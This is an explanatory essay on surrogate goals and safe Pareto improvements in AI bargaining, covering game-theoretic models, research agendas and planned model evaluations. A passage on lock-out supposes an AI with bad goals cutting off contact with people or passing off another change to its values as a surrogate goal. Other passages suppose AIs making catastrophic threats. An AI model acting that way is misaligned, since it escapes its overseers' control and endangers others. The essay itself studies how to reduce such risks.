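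CLR treats this as a serious problem in its current research plans. DiGiovanni compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks, and argues that the order of decisions matters. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand has something to lose from threats against the surrogate when it makes that decision. A person or AI that sets the demands before the agent has the surrogate goal can expect the later change to make failed bargaining do little harm. This is a reason to leave bargaining decisions to a successor that already has the surrogate goal, though that requires trusting the successor to make them.

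### Whether one side can adopt the idea alone

Shah objected that Kovarik treated an SPI as an agreement between two parties, when a caravan can commit by itself to treating toy guns like real ones and to resisting no more often than before. If the bandits keep using real guns, the caravan is no worse off.

Kovarik agreed that such a commitment could be valuable but thought it left the temptation in place. Once the bandits switch to toy guns, the caravan will want to resist more. Bandits who expect this will keep their real guns to discourage the caravan from changing its policy. Each side may also believe its own decision comes first and the other will adapt. In that case, the caravan resists, the bandits bring real guns and people get shot, which is the outcome the surrogate goal was meant to prevent.

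Shah answered that the caravan should commit not to resist more, and that an AI that would break such a commitment is badly designed. They eventually realized they had different commitments in mind. Kovarik was thinking of a caravan that promises to treat toy guns and real guns alike, a promise it could keep by resisting both. Shah was thinking of a caravan that first works out what it would do if only real guns existed, and then does the same when it faces toys. Bandits should switch to toys only for the second kind of caravan, since they could otherwise end up worse off than with real guns.

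Kovarik accepted the distinction but did not know how anyone could make Shah's stronger commitment. In a world where nobody had invented surrogate goals, the merchant might have had a different history and trained a different crew, so a promise to behave as in that world may not specify a particular policy. Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether the caravan had kept the promise.

Shah suggested that reputation could help. Bandits could learn which caravan honours its commitment and threaten that one with toy guns while still threatening the others with real ones, so the honest caravan would do better than its rivals. But as Kovarik pointed out, the bandits would need to know both whether a caravan accepts toy guns and whether it resists more often than it would have without them, and the second is much harder to observe.

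Shah and Kovarik disagreed partly because they had different situations in mind. Shah was thinking of a single powerful AI that acts for humanity and deals with other civilisations. It could settle its whole policy at once, and competitors would not push it to become more aggressive. Kovarik was thinking of many people and institutions whose AIs bargain with each other repeatedly. Those that use more aggressive AIs would outcompete the rest. Kovarik agreed that Shah's stronger commitment is more realistic for the single AI. The objection is therefore strongest when many developers compete and can keep replacing their agents.

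### How much harder bargaining would cancel the gain

The caravan game shows that agents may bargain harder, but whether this does more harm than good depends on how much more often they end up in conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of 100 disputes end in conflict and that each conflict causes 100 units of harm, for a total of 1,000.

Now suppose that half the counterparts accept a surrogate and that each conflict with them causes only 1 unit of harm. The average conflict then causes (100 + 1) ÷ 2 = 50.5 units. If 10% of disputes still end in conflict, total harm falls to 505 units. If agents bargain harder and the share rises to 15%, the total is about 758, which erases roughly half of the gain. At 20% it is 1,010, slightly more than before anyone used surrogates. The break-even point is 1,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 19.8%.

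| Share of counterparts that accept the surrogate | Total harm if 10% of disputes still end in conflict | Share of disputes ending in conflict at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 802 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 505 | 19.8% |
| 90% | 109 | 91.7% |
| 100% | 10 | Never |

Partial adoption is therefore the most dangerous situation. If every counterpart accepts the surrogate, conflict in every dispute would cause 100 units of harm, a tenth of the original total. If only a fifth accept it, a rise in conflict from 10% to 13% is enough to make things worse. The result also depends on how much harm a conflict over the surrogate causes. If it caused 20 units, for instance because the parties lose a valuable deal, the break-even conflict rate with half the counterparts accepting would fall from 19.8% to about 16.7%.

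These figures assume that agents bargain harder with everyone, including counterparts that still carry out real threats. If agents could tell the two groups apart and bargained harder only with counterparts that accept the surrogate, the harder bargaining could not cancel the gain. The 50 disputes with counterparts that don't accept it would still cause 500 units of harm, and the other 50 would cause at most 50. Most of the danger comes from agents that raise their demands in advance because they wrongly expect their counterpart to use the surrogate. Foreknowledge independence would rule this out, because it requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known that its counterpart would not use the surrogate.

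If an agent bargains harder only with counterparts that participate, those counterparts may prefer not to. Participation independence is meant to prevent this by keeping the agent's demands the same whether or not its counterpart participates.

### What happens when people have less to lose

No experiment appears to have measured whether people or AIs become more aggressive when they know that surrogate goals are available. The closest evidence comes from bargaining under compulsory arbitration, where a third party imposes a settlement if the two sides cannot agree. Arbitration makes failing to agree less harmful to both sides, because they no longer lose everything.

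Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, had pairs of people negotiate over a sum worth about 13 euros. They took turns making offers, and each offer from the third on reduced the sum. Without an arbitrator, about 10% of negotiations ended with both sides getting nothing. When a human arbitrator could impose any division after a failure, one in three negotiations ended in dispute. When the arbitrator had to choose between the two final offers, disputes rose only slightly, and equal splits rose from less than half of cases to 80%.

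With the rise from 10% to one third, the total harm in the illustration is about 1,680 if half the counterparts accept the surrogate, well above the original 1,000. About 71% would have to accept it for the total to stay at 1,000.

However, arbitration can encourage conflict for a reason that does not apply to surrogate goals. If arbitrators tend to split the difference between the two positions, an extreme demand earns a better settlement. But Kritikos also reports that in three earlier experiments, arbitration raised dispute rates even though a computer drew the settlements at random and bargainers could not influence them. A natural explanation is that arbitration made failing to agree less harmful to the bargainers. Kritikos adds that the awards guaranteed a reasonable result on average, which made it attractive to hold out for more.

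One of these experiments, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990), also compared kinds of arbitration. It found fewer disputes when the arbitrator's awards varied more, which made arbitration worse for people who dislike risk. *Alternative dispute resolution* (Dickinson, 2014), a review of the evidence, concludes that common arbitration procedures lead to more disputes than strikes and lockouts do, and that bargainers can come to rely on arbitration. Non-binding recommendations worked better in experiments, bringing the two sides' positions closer and reducing disputes even when they had no effect on the final award.

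In all these experiments, the people who negotiated were also the ones who lost less if bargaining failed. With a surrogate goal, the agent that negotiates still counts an executed threat as a full loss, and only the principal is spared. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how principals might behave when they choose or train an agent than about how the agent would behave afterwards. They involved small sums, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a dispute between powerful AIs.

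Language models let researchers study the agent's side directly. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model might give in less often if it knew a threat was aimed only at a surrogate, since nobody would suffer if it refused. They therefore divided the decision into three steps. The model first checks for a threat against the surrogate, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one. Finally, it decides how to respond to the rewritten version in a separate context that need not mention surrogates.

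They tested this in 101 scenarios, sampling 20 responses for each. The three-step method and further training on example responses both came close to reproducing the models' ordinary rates of giving in. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much worse. A designer can thus prevent the reduced harm of conflict from influencing an agent when it decides. The experiment did not test whether designers would resist the temptation to use a more stubborn model for the last step, and Kovarik's objection applies to that choice.

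### Why people do not already use them

Kovarik expects SPIs to "add up to normality", meaning that they may turn out to be a new description of informal methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits. Kovarik gives this a probability of 75% but calls the number a wild guess. In reply to a question from Oesterheld, Kovarik said the phrase did not mean that SPIs would be irrelevant to AIs. But Kovarik did not expect them to transform human society, because people cannot make the necessary commitments. Kovarik would also bet that where SPIs can work for people, people mostly use them or something equivalent already.

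If SPIs work, people should already be using them at least a little, because people are partly transparent to one another and can make some promises binding through contracts and financial incentives. Kovarik thought some familiar behavior might count as an SPI, such as shouting at someone instead of hitting them, or fighting with fists instead of knives. But people may hold back simply because they fear the police or want to stay popular, which would not require anything like an SPI.

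DiGiovanni mentions two clearer precedents, single combat and counting coup, but notes important differences. In single combat, two champions fight in place of their armies. In counting coup, a practice among Native Americans of the Great Plains, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. Single combat resembles a simulated war more than a surrogate goal, because a less destructive contest settles the original dispute.

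Kovarik knew of no explicit examples in law or politics, but knew little about either field. Companies might like to agree on milder forms of competition, but competition law often forbids such agreements because customers benefit from the rivalry. In blackmail cases, people may avoid a formal arrangement because it would mean admitting to something illegal or immoral.

Shah offered several other explanations. People and institutions struggle to make credible commitments and are not very good at acting as though they had different goals. In a repeated interaction, a single caravan that ignores toy guns may be enough to make the bandits return to real ones. Modern societies have also made many threats impossible or illegal, so there is less need for methods that make threats milder.

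Kovarik thinks SPIs might work better for AIs than for people, because AIs may be better at making credible commitments and showing one another how they will behave. But even an AI that reliably keeps its commitments still bargains with the policy it had when it made them, and its principal may have chosen a more aggressive policy because conflict would do less harm.

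## When agents would choose to take part

Even when an SPI would benefit everyone, some parties may turn it down because each has to decide whether to use it without knowing how the others will respond.

### Four reasons to stay out

DiGiovanni describes three worries that could keep an agent from taking part. Counterparts that also take part might bargain more aggressively, counterparts that stay out might bargain more aggressively, or the parties might insist on different SPIs. Oesterheld has pointed to a fourth problem, that an agent may prefer another strategy to both its default and the improved version of that default.

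In the expected-value model, these conditions belong to q, the chance that the conditions for the idea hold. The values below are illustrative.

| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Counterparts that take part do not bargain harder | 0.7 |
| Counterparts that stay out do not bargain harder | 0.8 |
| The parties settle on the same SPI | 0.8 |
| No other strategy looks better | 0.7 |

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.31, close to the central value of 0.3 for q. Although each condition is likely to hold, requiring all four removes more than two thirds of the benefit. The conditions are probably not independent, since AIs that reason well about one are likely to reason well about the rest. q could be as high as 0.7 if the conditions tend to hold or fail together, or close to zero if they tend to fail in different cases.

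### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study agents that act through computer programs. Each agent submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Each picks the program it expects to do best, given its beliefs about what the other will submit. These beliefs can be wrong, so the agents may still clash.

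In the main example, two people ask AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting. The first person gains 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, while the second gains 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Each gains 1 from slot 3, and neither gains anything if they don't meet. The first person could submit a stubborn program that always picks slot 1, or a flexible one that picks slot 2 if the second person's program always picks slot 2, and slot 1 otherwise.

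Let r be the probability that the second person's program is flexible. The stubborn program then earns 3r on average and the flexible one earns 1 − r, so the stubborn program does better on average whenever r is above one quarter. If each person thinks the other's program is flexible with probability above one quarter, both submit stubborn programs and they never meet.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever program its owner would have used by default:

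1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes a fallback that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the two proposals match, both programs carry out the fallback. Otherwise the default outcome stands.

The assistants could use slot 3 as their fallback. DiGiovanni's research agenda gives an example with higher stakes, where A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A's default program demands a 50% share. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. Suppose full control of the successor's values is worth 100 units to either side, a fight for control without the device is worth 10 to each, and the device does each side 100 units of harm.

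With the default programs, A demands 50% and B demands 80%. These demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device and each side gets −100. If both sides renegotiate and propose a fight without the device, their demands stay the same, but each gets 10. If only one side renegotiates, or they propose different fallbacks, B triggers the device as before.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain beliefs, no party expects to lose by making its program renegotiate. If the fallbacks match, party A does at least as well as it would have without renegotiating. If they don't match, A's program does what its default would have done, so A doesn't expect to lose as long as it believes that B's program will respond as it would have to the default. The proof shows only that renegotiating is at least as good as not renegotiating. To conclude that agents will renegotiate, DiGiovanni and colleagues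 also assume that an agent will choose to do so if it doesn't expect to lose by it.

### The most that renegotiation can guarantee

Even if both agents want to renegotiate, they may propose different fallbacks. They can reduce this risk by each listing the fallbacks they would accept and using an agreed rule to choose from the overlap. The first person in the meeting example could list slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either side. If the second person accepts slot 1, the first gets a payoff of 3. If not, they can still meet in slot 3.

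Each agent has to adjust its list to the other's program. If an agent accepted a mediocre fallback from everyone, the rule might select that fallback even when the other agent would have accepted something better.

An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that, under the right beliefs, each agent is willing to list enough fallbacks to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. They call this pair of lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting example it is 1 for each person, which they get from slot 3. In the doomsday example it is 0 for each side, because each side's worst efficient outcome is that the other gets everything.

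This bound comes from the agents' incentives. If A adds fallbacks that give B no more than B's lowest efficient payoff, or no more than B would have got anyway, B has no reason to bargain harder. If A offers more, B can delete A's favorite outcomes from its own list and hold out for the outcome that gives it more. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can hold beliefs under which they never improve on the Pareto meet minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

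The guarantee is most valuable when conflict would be much worse than surrender. With the doomsday device, the two sides end up 300 units short of the 100 they could have shared. With only the guaranteed payoffs, they are 100 units short, so the guarantee removes at least two thirds of the loss. If each side lost 10,000 units to the device, the guarantee would remove 99.5% of the loss. This suits the aim of preventing the worst threats from being carried out, even though the guarantee does little to make settlements fair.

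A very spiteful counterpart could make the guarantee almost worthless. If B wants A to suffer above all else, an outcome in which A suffers terribly may be efficient because every alternative is worse for B, and A's lowest efficient payoff would then be terrible.

### What the result depends on

The theorems assume that everyone knows all the payoffs and that programs can read each other exactly. DiGiovanni and colleagues see looser versions of such commitments in smart contracts, which carry out transactions automatically, and in proposed climate laws that would bind a country only if other countries passed matching ones. DiGiovanni's agenda lists three further assumptions that need more work.

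The argument assumes that the parties commit simultaneously, or at least without influencing each other. Powerful AIs might instead announce their commitments early to influence their rivals, or base a commitment on the beliefs that led a rival to make its own. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) suggests the core argument doesn't need this assumption, but the researchers still need to check this. If AIs close their information channels before bargaining, their commitments may be nearly simultaneous in practice.

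The second assumption is that an agent expects counterparts that stay out not to punish it for being willing to take part. This is reasonable if A offers a fallback only to counterparts that don't demand more from agents that use SPIs. If B demanded more because A was willing to renegotiate, B would lose the fallback that made a tougher demand look safe.

However, B may not base its demands on such precise information. It might avoid studying A's program closely for fear of being exploited, and use a rough rule instead, such as "demand more from anyone who uses SPIs". B might apply this rule even though it uses no SPIs itself. If such rules are common, the chance that outsiders don't bargain harder could be 0.4 instead of 0.8, which would halve q.

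The set-based version of the algorithm also has a flaw, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with finding. It offers the extra fallback to anyone who uses the same general kind of renegotiation program, however aggressively they use it. In the doomsday example, B would normally risk −100 by rejecting every fallback except its favorite. If A always accepts a fallback worth 0 to each side, B gets 0 at worst, so holding out is less dangerous. A could probably fix this by making the offer only if B does not respond by renegotiating harder. DiGiovanni thinks this should be straightforward but has not confirmed it formally.

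In July 2026, DiGiovanni and colleagues revised their plain-language account, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, to tone down some of their claims about how plausible the assumptions are. It now describes the assumptions about beliefs as arguably strong.

The third assumption is that agents can verify what a program would have done in other circumstances. A needs to know that B would still have demanded 80% if A could not renegotiate. A can check this by reading B's code if the code contains the whole decision. Checking is much harder if a person or a large neural network chose the demand before anyone wrote the code.

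Surrogate goals may avoid this third problem. If B gives its AI a surrogate goal and lets the AI do all the bargaining, A may only need to verify that the AI has the new goal. DiGiovanni also leaves open whether surrogate goals need the assumptions about beliefs.

But an AI's goals are hard to verify. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that an outsider seems to need a very clear view of how a representative makes decisions to know that it is pursuing a substitute goal. They study SPIs based on promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. Those SPIs are easier to verify, but they are joint agreements or promises about particular actions, not surrogate goals.

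The order of decisions also matters more for surrogate goals. DiGiovanni (2026) notes in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* that an agent may have to adopt its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. If it commits to its demands first, it may destroy others' incentive to take part, which is one form of lock-out.

### Two standards for unchanged demands

An agent can satisfy participation independence and still violate foreknowledge independence.

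Suppose A expects most counterparts to use SPIs, so it is not very afraid of a failed negotiation and demands 60% from everyone. It would have demanded only 50% from B if it had known in advance that B would not take part. A satisfies participation independence, because it demands 60% from B whether or not B takes part, but it violates foreknowledge independence, because knowing B's choice in advance would have changed its demand.

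If B demands 45% and does not take part, the demands add up to 105% and the two sides fight. If A had demanded 50%, the total would have been 95% and they could have reached a deal. A demanded more because it expected SPIs to make conflict less harmful, and this led to a fight even though B never used one.

Under participation independence, B is willing to join because it faces a demand for 60% either way, and joining gives it a better outcome if the two agents clash. In the 2025 theorems, participation independence holds automatically because agents choose their programs independently and their renegotiation programs keep the same demands. Participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are together enough for each agent to prefer an SPI.

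Foreknowledge independence mainly guards against new conflicts with counterparts that don't use SPIs. Failing to meet this standard therefore affects b, the harm that the work adds, as well as q. DiGiovanni says that some researchers consider the standard important but that the exact argument for it is less clear than the one for participation independence. Both definitions are provisional.

Foreknowledge independence would probably be harder for a developer to achieve, because it also rules out raising demands in advance through choices about training. If it proves necessary, there is a stronger case for adopting the surrogate goal before anyone sets the demands.

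### Better than the default but perhaps not the best

The fourth condition in the table concerns what Oesterheld calls the justification gap. An SPI is better for everyone than a particular default, but not necessarily better than every other strategy the agents could have chosen.

Bob's dispute with Alice shows the difference. If his agent refuses 10% of threats, Bob expects to lose 5.5 by default and 4.5 with the surrogate goal. He could instead commit the agent never to concede. If there is then a 20% chance that Alice threatens him anyway and runs the advertisements, his expected loss is 2, which looks better than adopting the surrogate goal and conceding as often as before.

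To solve this, Oesterheld proposes adopting the surrogate goal first and considering other commitments afterwards. Bob's agent then counts burned money as a loss of 10, so it compares an expected loss of 5.5 from its usual policy with a loss of 2 from never conceding. It makes the same decision Bob would have made without the surrogate goal. But if Alice carries out a threat, she burns money instead of running advertisements, and Bob loses nothing. The surrogate goal adds to the benefit of never conceding, provided Alice is no more willing to make threats than before.

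As with the agent's demands, Bob has to leave this choice to an agent that already has the surrogate goal.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach could close the gap in another way. They show how to improve any program an agent might choose, so the agent can start with its favorite strategy, however tough, and add renegotiation to it. It then has no better default to compare with the SPI. This works only if the beliefs the theorem requires are reasonable.

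### Agreeing on one improvement

When several SPIs are available, the parties may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It can recreate the original bargaining problem, because different SPIs may favor different parties.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a dispute that shows how this can happen. Two countries want a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or sending its navy. The countries agree to write their choices on slips of paper and then act according to a lottery that depends on what both wrote. The lotteries include actions the countries would not normally have chosen, which lets both gain.

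Sauerberg and Oesterheld choose the lotteries so that each payoff is 0.6 times the original one plus 2. This leaves the strategic structure unchanged, so the countries should make the same choices, and neither ends up worse off. Lotteries that multiply all payoffs by 0.8 and add 2 for one country and 1 for the other would also produce SPIs, though lopsided ones. The first country's payoff comes first in the table.

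| Choices | Original game | Even version | Favoring the first | Favoring the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 3.6, 2.6 | 2.6, 3.6 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 6, 1 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 1, 6 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | −6, −7 | −7, −6 |

Whatever the two countries choose, each gets 1 more from the lopsided version that favors it than from the one that favors its rival. If both insist on their preferred version, they have to play the original game and may end up in a naval war.

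The Pareto meet minimum solves part of this problem, since it guarantees each side a minimum without requiring them to agree on one improvement. But it would not help in the seaway dispute. If one country claims the whole seaway and the other claims only the disputed part, international outrage leaves the first with −10 and the second with 10. This outcome is efficient, because no alternative is as good for the second country. Each side's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is therefore −10, no better than the naval war.

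Surrogate goals need less agreement than joint SPIs, because the target can adopt one by itself and the threatener then chooses which threat to make. The third condition is therefore more likely to hold for surrogate goals. But the parties can still disagree about the discount. Bob might offer to treat $95 of burned money like $100 of advertisements. Alice could reply that she will keep threatening the advertisements until he treats $50 of burned money that way. If neither gives way and Bob's agent refuses her demand, she runs the advertisements.

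### How uncertainty weakens the target's position

A threatener willing to use the surrogate may still not choose it in a particular case. In Baumann's model of private information, a bigger discount deflects more threats. The model also helps estimate h, the share of harm removed.

Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution to estimate what the target loses in bargaining. This solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Let T be the harm to the target, C the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, and k the threat's credibility, from 0 to 1. The target concedes k(T − C) ÷ 2. If T is 10, C is 2 and k is 0.5, it concedes 2. If the surrogate goal reduces C to 1, the concession rises to 2.25, because the threatener has less to lose if bargaining fails.

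The table shows the harm that the surrogate prevents minus this bargaining loss. The values are based on the same normal distributions as before, assuming that the surrogate is fully credible, the threatener carries out 10% of its threats, and k is 0.5.

| Average discount | Threats deflected | Bargaining loss | Net gain if T is 10 | Net gain if T is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.36 | 4.86 |
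| 1 | 76% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.51 | 0.41 | 8.70 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.75 | 0.23 | 9.08 |

When T is 10, the best discount is about 1.2 and deflects roughly 80% of threats. When T is 100, the best discount is about 3.1 and deflects nearly 99%. A target facing a catastrophic threat therefore has reason to accept a worse bargaining position to make deflection very likely. The central value of h, 0.9, corresponds to a discount of about 1.8, at which the bargaining loss is more than three times as large as with no discount.

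Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers a different case, where the threatener is unsure how vulnerable each goal is to threats. Vulnerability can include how much the target cares about the goal and how many resources the threat takes to carry out. Both sides know how uncertain the threatener is. The threatener targets the surrogate goal only if it expects to gain more than by threatening the original goal.

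If the threatener's payoff rises in proportion to vulnerability, the surrogate goal needs to be only slightly more vulnerable on average than the original goal for the threatener to target it. But if the payoff grows more slowly at high levels of vulnerability, the threatener is risk-averse and may prefer to target the original goal because it understands that goal better.

Baumann illustrates this by assuming that vulnerability is lognormally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. If vulnerability is x, the threatener's payoff is 1 − 1/x, so the threatener does very badly if the target barely cares, but gains little from extra vulnerability once x is high. Suppose the threatener knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of exactly 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the surrogate's vulnerability. The threatener then prefers to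 threaten the surrogate only if the surrogate's average vulnerability is above e^(σ²).

| Uncertainty about the surrogate (σ) | Average vulnerability needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Just above 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55 |

With σ at 2, the surrogate would have to be about 55 times as vulnerable as the original goal, which would make the target extremely easy to exploit. Baumann doubts that real threateners' payoffs necessarily create such a severe trade-off. If a threatener's payoff rises at an increasing rate with vulnerability, the uncertainty would attract the threatener, and the surrogate could be less vulnerable on average than the original goal.

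The target can more easily choose how much its surrogate matters than control how uncertain the threatener is. An AI that could prove how it responds to threats against the surrogate might reduce that uncertainty (σ) from 2 to 0.5, and the vulnerability it needs would then fall from about 55 to 1.3.

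## Whether advanced AIs would adopt them without help

An AI able to threaten a rival with catastrophe should also be able to read the published papers on surrogate goals, or to come up with the idea itself. If it would adopt a surrogate goal anyway, work done now hardly raises the chance of adoption, which is d in the expected-value model. This objection applies even if the idea is sound, and it gets stronger the more clearly surrogate goals benefit everyone.

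### How likely adoption is by default

The theory partly supports the objection. DiGiovanni and colleagues called the conditions of their 2025 theorem mild, and under those conditions every player prefers a program that renegotiates. AIs that understood the proof and held the required beliefs would not need to be persuaded to use such a program. DiGiovanni also thinks the AIs that transform the world will most likely be better placed than people to implement SPIs, partly because they will be better at making commitments.

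CLR accepts much of the objection. DiGiovanni writes in its April 2026 agenda that AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but that this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". People or AIs may close off the option by mistake before they have thought about it carefully. AIs may also become more capable in general without getting good at reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

The room for impact is d = (1 − a) × f, where a is the chance that AIs adopt surrogate goals without help and f is the share of failures to adopt them that the work would prevent.

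| Chance of adoption without help (a) | d if f is 1% | d if f is 10% | d if f is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The central value of 0.02 used earlier corresponds to a = 80% and f = 10%. If a is 95% instead, the benefit in the expected-value model falls from 0.216 to 0.054. The agenda estimates neither number.

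Even if a is low, the work might not be worthwhile. If the assumptions about beliefs are stronger than "mild" suggested, AIs may be less likely to adopt SPIs. But AIs without those beliefs might have good reasons to refuse, in which case explaining the idea would not change their minds. The work helps most if AIs would want to use surrogate goals but an earlier decision prevents them.

The average chance of adoption may also be a poor guide to how much harm remains. For example, if 90% of futures have careful AIs that adopt surrogate goals 95% of the time, and 10% have hasty AIs that adopt them 30% of the time, adoption is 88.5% likely overall. But if 80% of the preventable harm is in the futures with hasty AIs, then 57% of all preventable harm is in futures where AIs do not adopt surrogate goals. Research may also have the least influence in the futures with hasty AIs, so f could be lower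 there.

### Losing the ability to use them

DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of lock-out. In implementation lock-out, an early decision leaves an AI unable to use an SPI even if it wants to. The decision could be a promise or a treaty, but DiGiovanni also counts changes to an AI's values or to how it makes decisions as commitments.

In DiGiovanni's example, a developer worries that its AI might drift from its original goals, so it forbids the AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AIs then kills all humans. The surviving AI could protect itself from threats by adopting a surrogate goal, but nobody is left to approve one. Its lack of a surrogate goal could matter a great deal even with no people alive, because a rival could threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds.

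DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot reach any human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. But the AI itself would have to judge whether both conditions held. An AI with bad goals might cut off contact with people, or describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal.

A ban on changing its values might still let the AI achieve concession equivalence by changing only how it responds to threats. But its rivals might find such a policy harder to check than a new goal, and a strict developer could forbid both.

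Crude instructions to a successor can have the same effect as a ban. Suppose the two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource tell it to do so whatever happens. Neither successor can then accept a milder fallback when the demands clash. If a real fight would leave each side with the equivalent of 10%, and a simulated fight between equals would give each 50% on average, a clause allowing the simulation would gain each side an average of 40 percentage points in a clash, without lowering either demand. Adding the clause does a side no harm if the rival does not bargain harder because of it.

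Even without lock-out, AIs might adopt SPIs only after the first serious conflicts have broken out, so preventing lock-out would leave some of the risk of conflict. DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld and Sauerberg with this point but gives it less weight in the agenda, because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to use it.

### Losing the reason to use them

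In incentive lock-out, the parties could still use an SPI, but earlier commitments have removed at least one side's reason to take part. Bob's dispute with Alice shows how this can happen with a surrogate goal.

Suppose Bob's agent needs a permanent policy for responding to Alice's threats, and that Alice carries out 60% of the threats it refuses. Bob loses 5 if the agent concedes. He loses 6 on average if it refuses a threat to run advertisements, so without a surrogate goal he would have it concede. An agent that already has the surrogate goal counts burned money as a loss of 10. Refusing a threat to burn money therefore also means an average loss of 6, compared with 5 for conceding, so this agent concedes too.

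Now suppose Bob sets the policy first, knowing that the surrogate goal will follow. Like the merchant with the caravan, he expects to lose nothing if the agent refuses, so he orders it never to concede.

If Alice foresees this, she can visibly commit to the real threat, the advertisements, before Bob sets the policy, as the bandits could. Bob then tells the agent to concede. Alice gets her 5, but the surrogate goal no longer protects Bob if the agent refuses by mistake. Giving the agent the goal afterwards would not help, because Alice has already committed to ignoring it.

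This is why a surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitment. Taken literally, that could mean adopting it very early, since a company that trains an AI to drive hard bargains with suppliers has already settled part of how the AI will bargain. But if the company did so without thinking about SPIs, the AI is no more aggressive than it would have been anyway. The decisions most likely to cause trouble are those that people or AIs make because they expect a surrogate goal later.

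Waiting can be dangerous too. DiGiovanni notes that agents may find it harder to give one another a reason to use SPIs when one side commits first. If so, an AI that takes time to think before committing might move second and lose its chance to use them. Advice to avoid hasty commitments could then discourage an AI from making the one commitment it needed to make early. Researchers do not yet know how often avoiding haste conflicts with committing in time, which makes it hard to turn the theory into simple advice for developers.

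### Testing models for these mistakes

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies might make safe Pareto improvements more likely. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests that look for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR included both in its April agenda, along with preparation for research by AIs.

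The tests check for several kinds of failure. A model might recommend a commitment that rules out SPIs, perhaps because a user asked for one, or fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. It might misjudge whether a proposal is an SPI even when given the definition. It might also treat a contested question as settled, or make a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs despite having the time and tools.

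Experts still disagree about much of the theory, so DiGiovanni wants to count only clear mistakes. Rejecting an SPI because of a muddled argument about the other side's incentives would count, but rejecting one for a legitimate reason would not. The plan is to start with conversations, then have models negotiate through agents that delegate to other agents, and later use richer settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. CLR also wants to test whether simple help, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs, improves its behaviour.

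By the summer, CLR had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs. The summer update gives no failure rates. A guide by DiGiovanni (2026), *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, explains how to run the tests, what to try next and what should count as clearly bad.

CLR acknowledges in its agenda that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that results from current models may not apply to later ones. Training models to avoid these failures could also have large unwanted effects on their other behaviour. Partly for this reason, CLR focuses on narrow errors rather than on how models bargain in general. If CLR learns little from the tests, it plans to put more effort into the other two parts of the agenda.

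The tests may be more useful for checking the advice current models give than for forecasting what future AIs will do, because current models are a poor stand-in for AIs that can bind their successors. But people may well ask current models for help when they write an AI's rules or plan a negotiation, and a model that approves an irreversible demand without mentioning alternatives could contribute to lock-out now.

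### Warning developers without asking for much

The second workstream combines theory with an appeal to AI companies. CLR wants to collect scenarios in which people or AIs lock out SPIs and turn them into a short checklist of warning signs. It also wants to work out which bargaining decisions developers would have to leave to successors that already have surrogate goals. The answer depends on whether participation independence is enough or foreknowledge independence is also necessary.

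The appeal is for technical staff who make decisions about training and deployment but may not know the relevant game theory. It would explain SPIs, show examples of models reasoning badly about them and describe ordinary practices that could cause lock-out. CLR would ask for easy precautions, such as the exception to the ban on changing values, and would not press for expensive changes to training. Another simple measure would be to add good explanations of SPIs to training data.

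The request is easier to accept because it requires little, but it may not address the main source of the danger. DiGiovanni acknowledges that most lock-out could come from a general race to make commitments first, which a checklist would do little to stop. Most lock-out could instead come from mistakes that people and AIs would avoid without a checklist if they knew more about SPIs.

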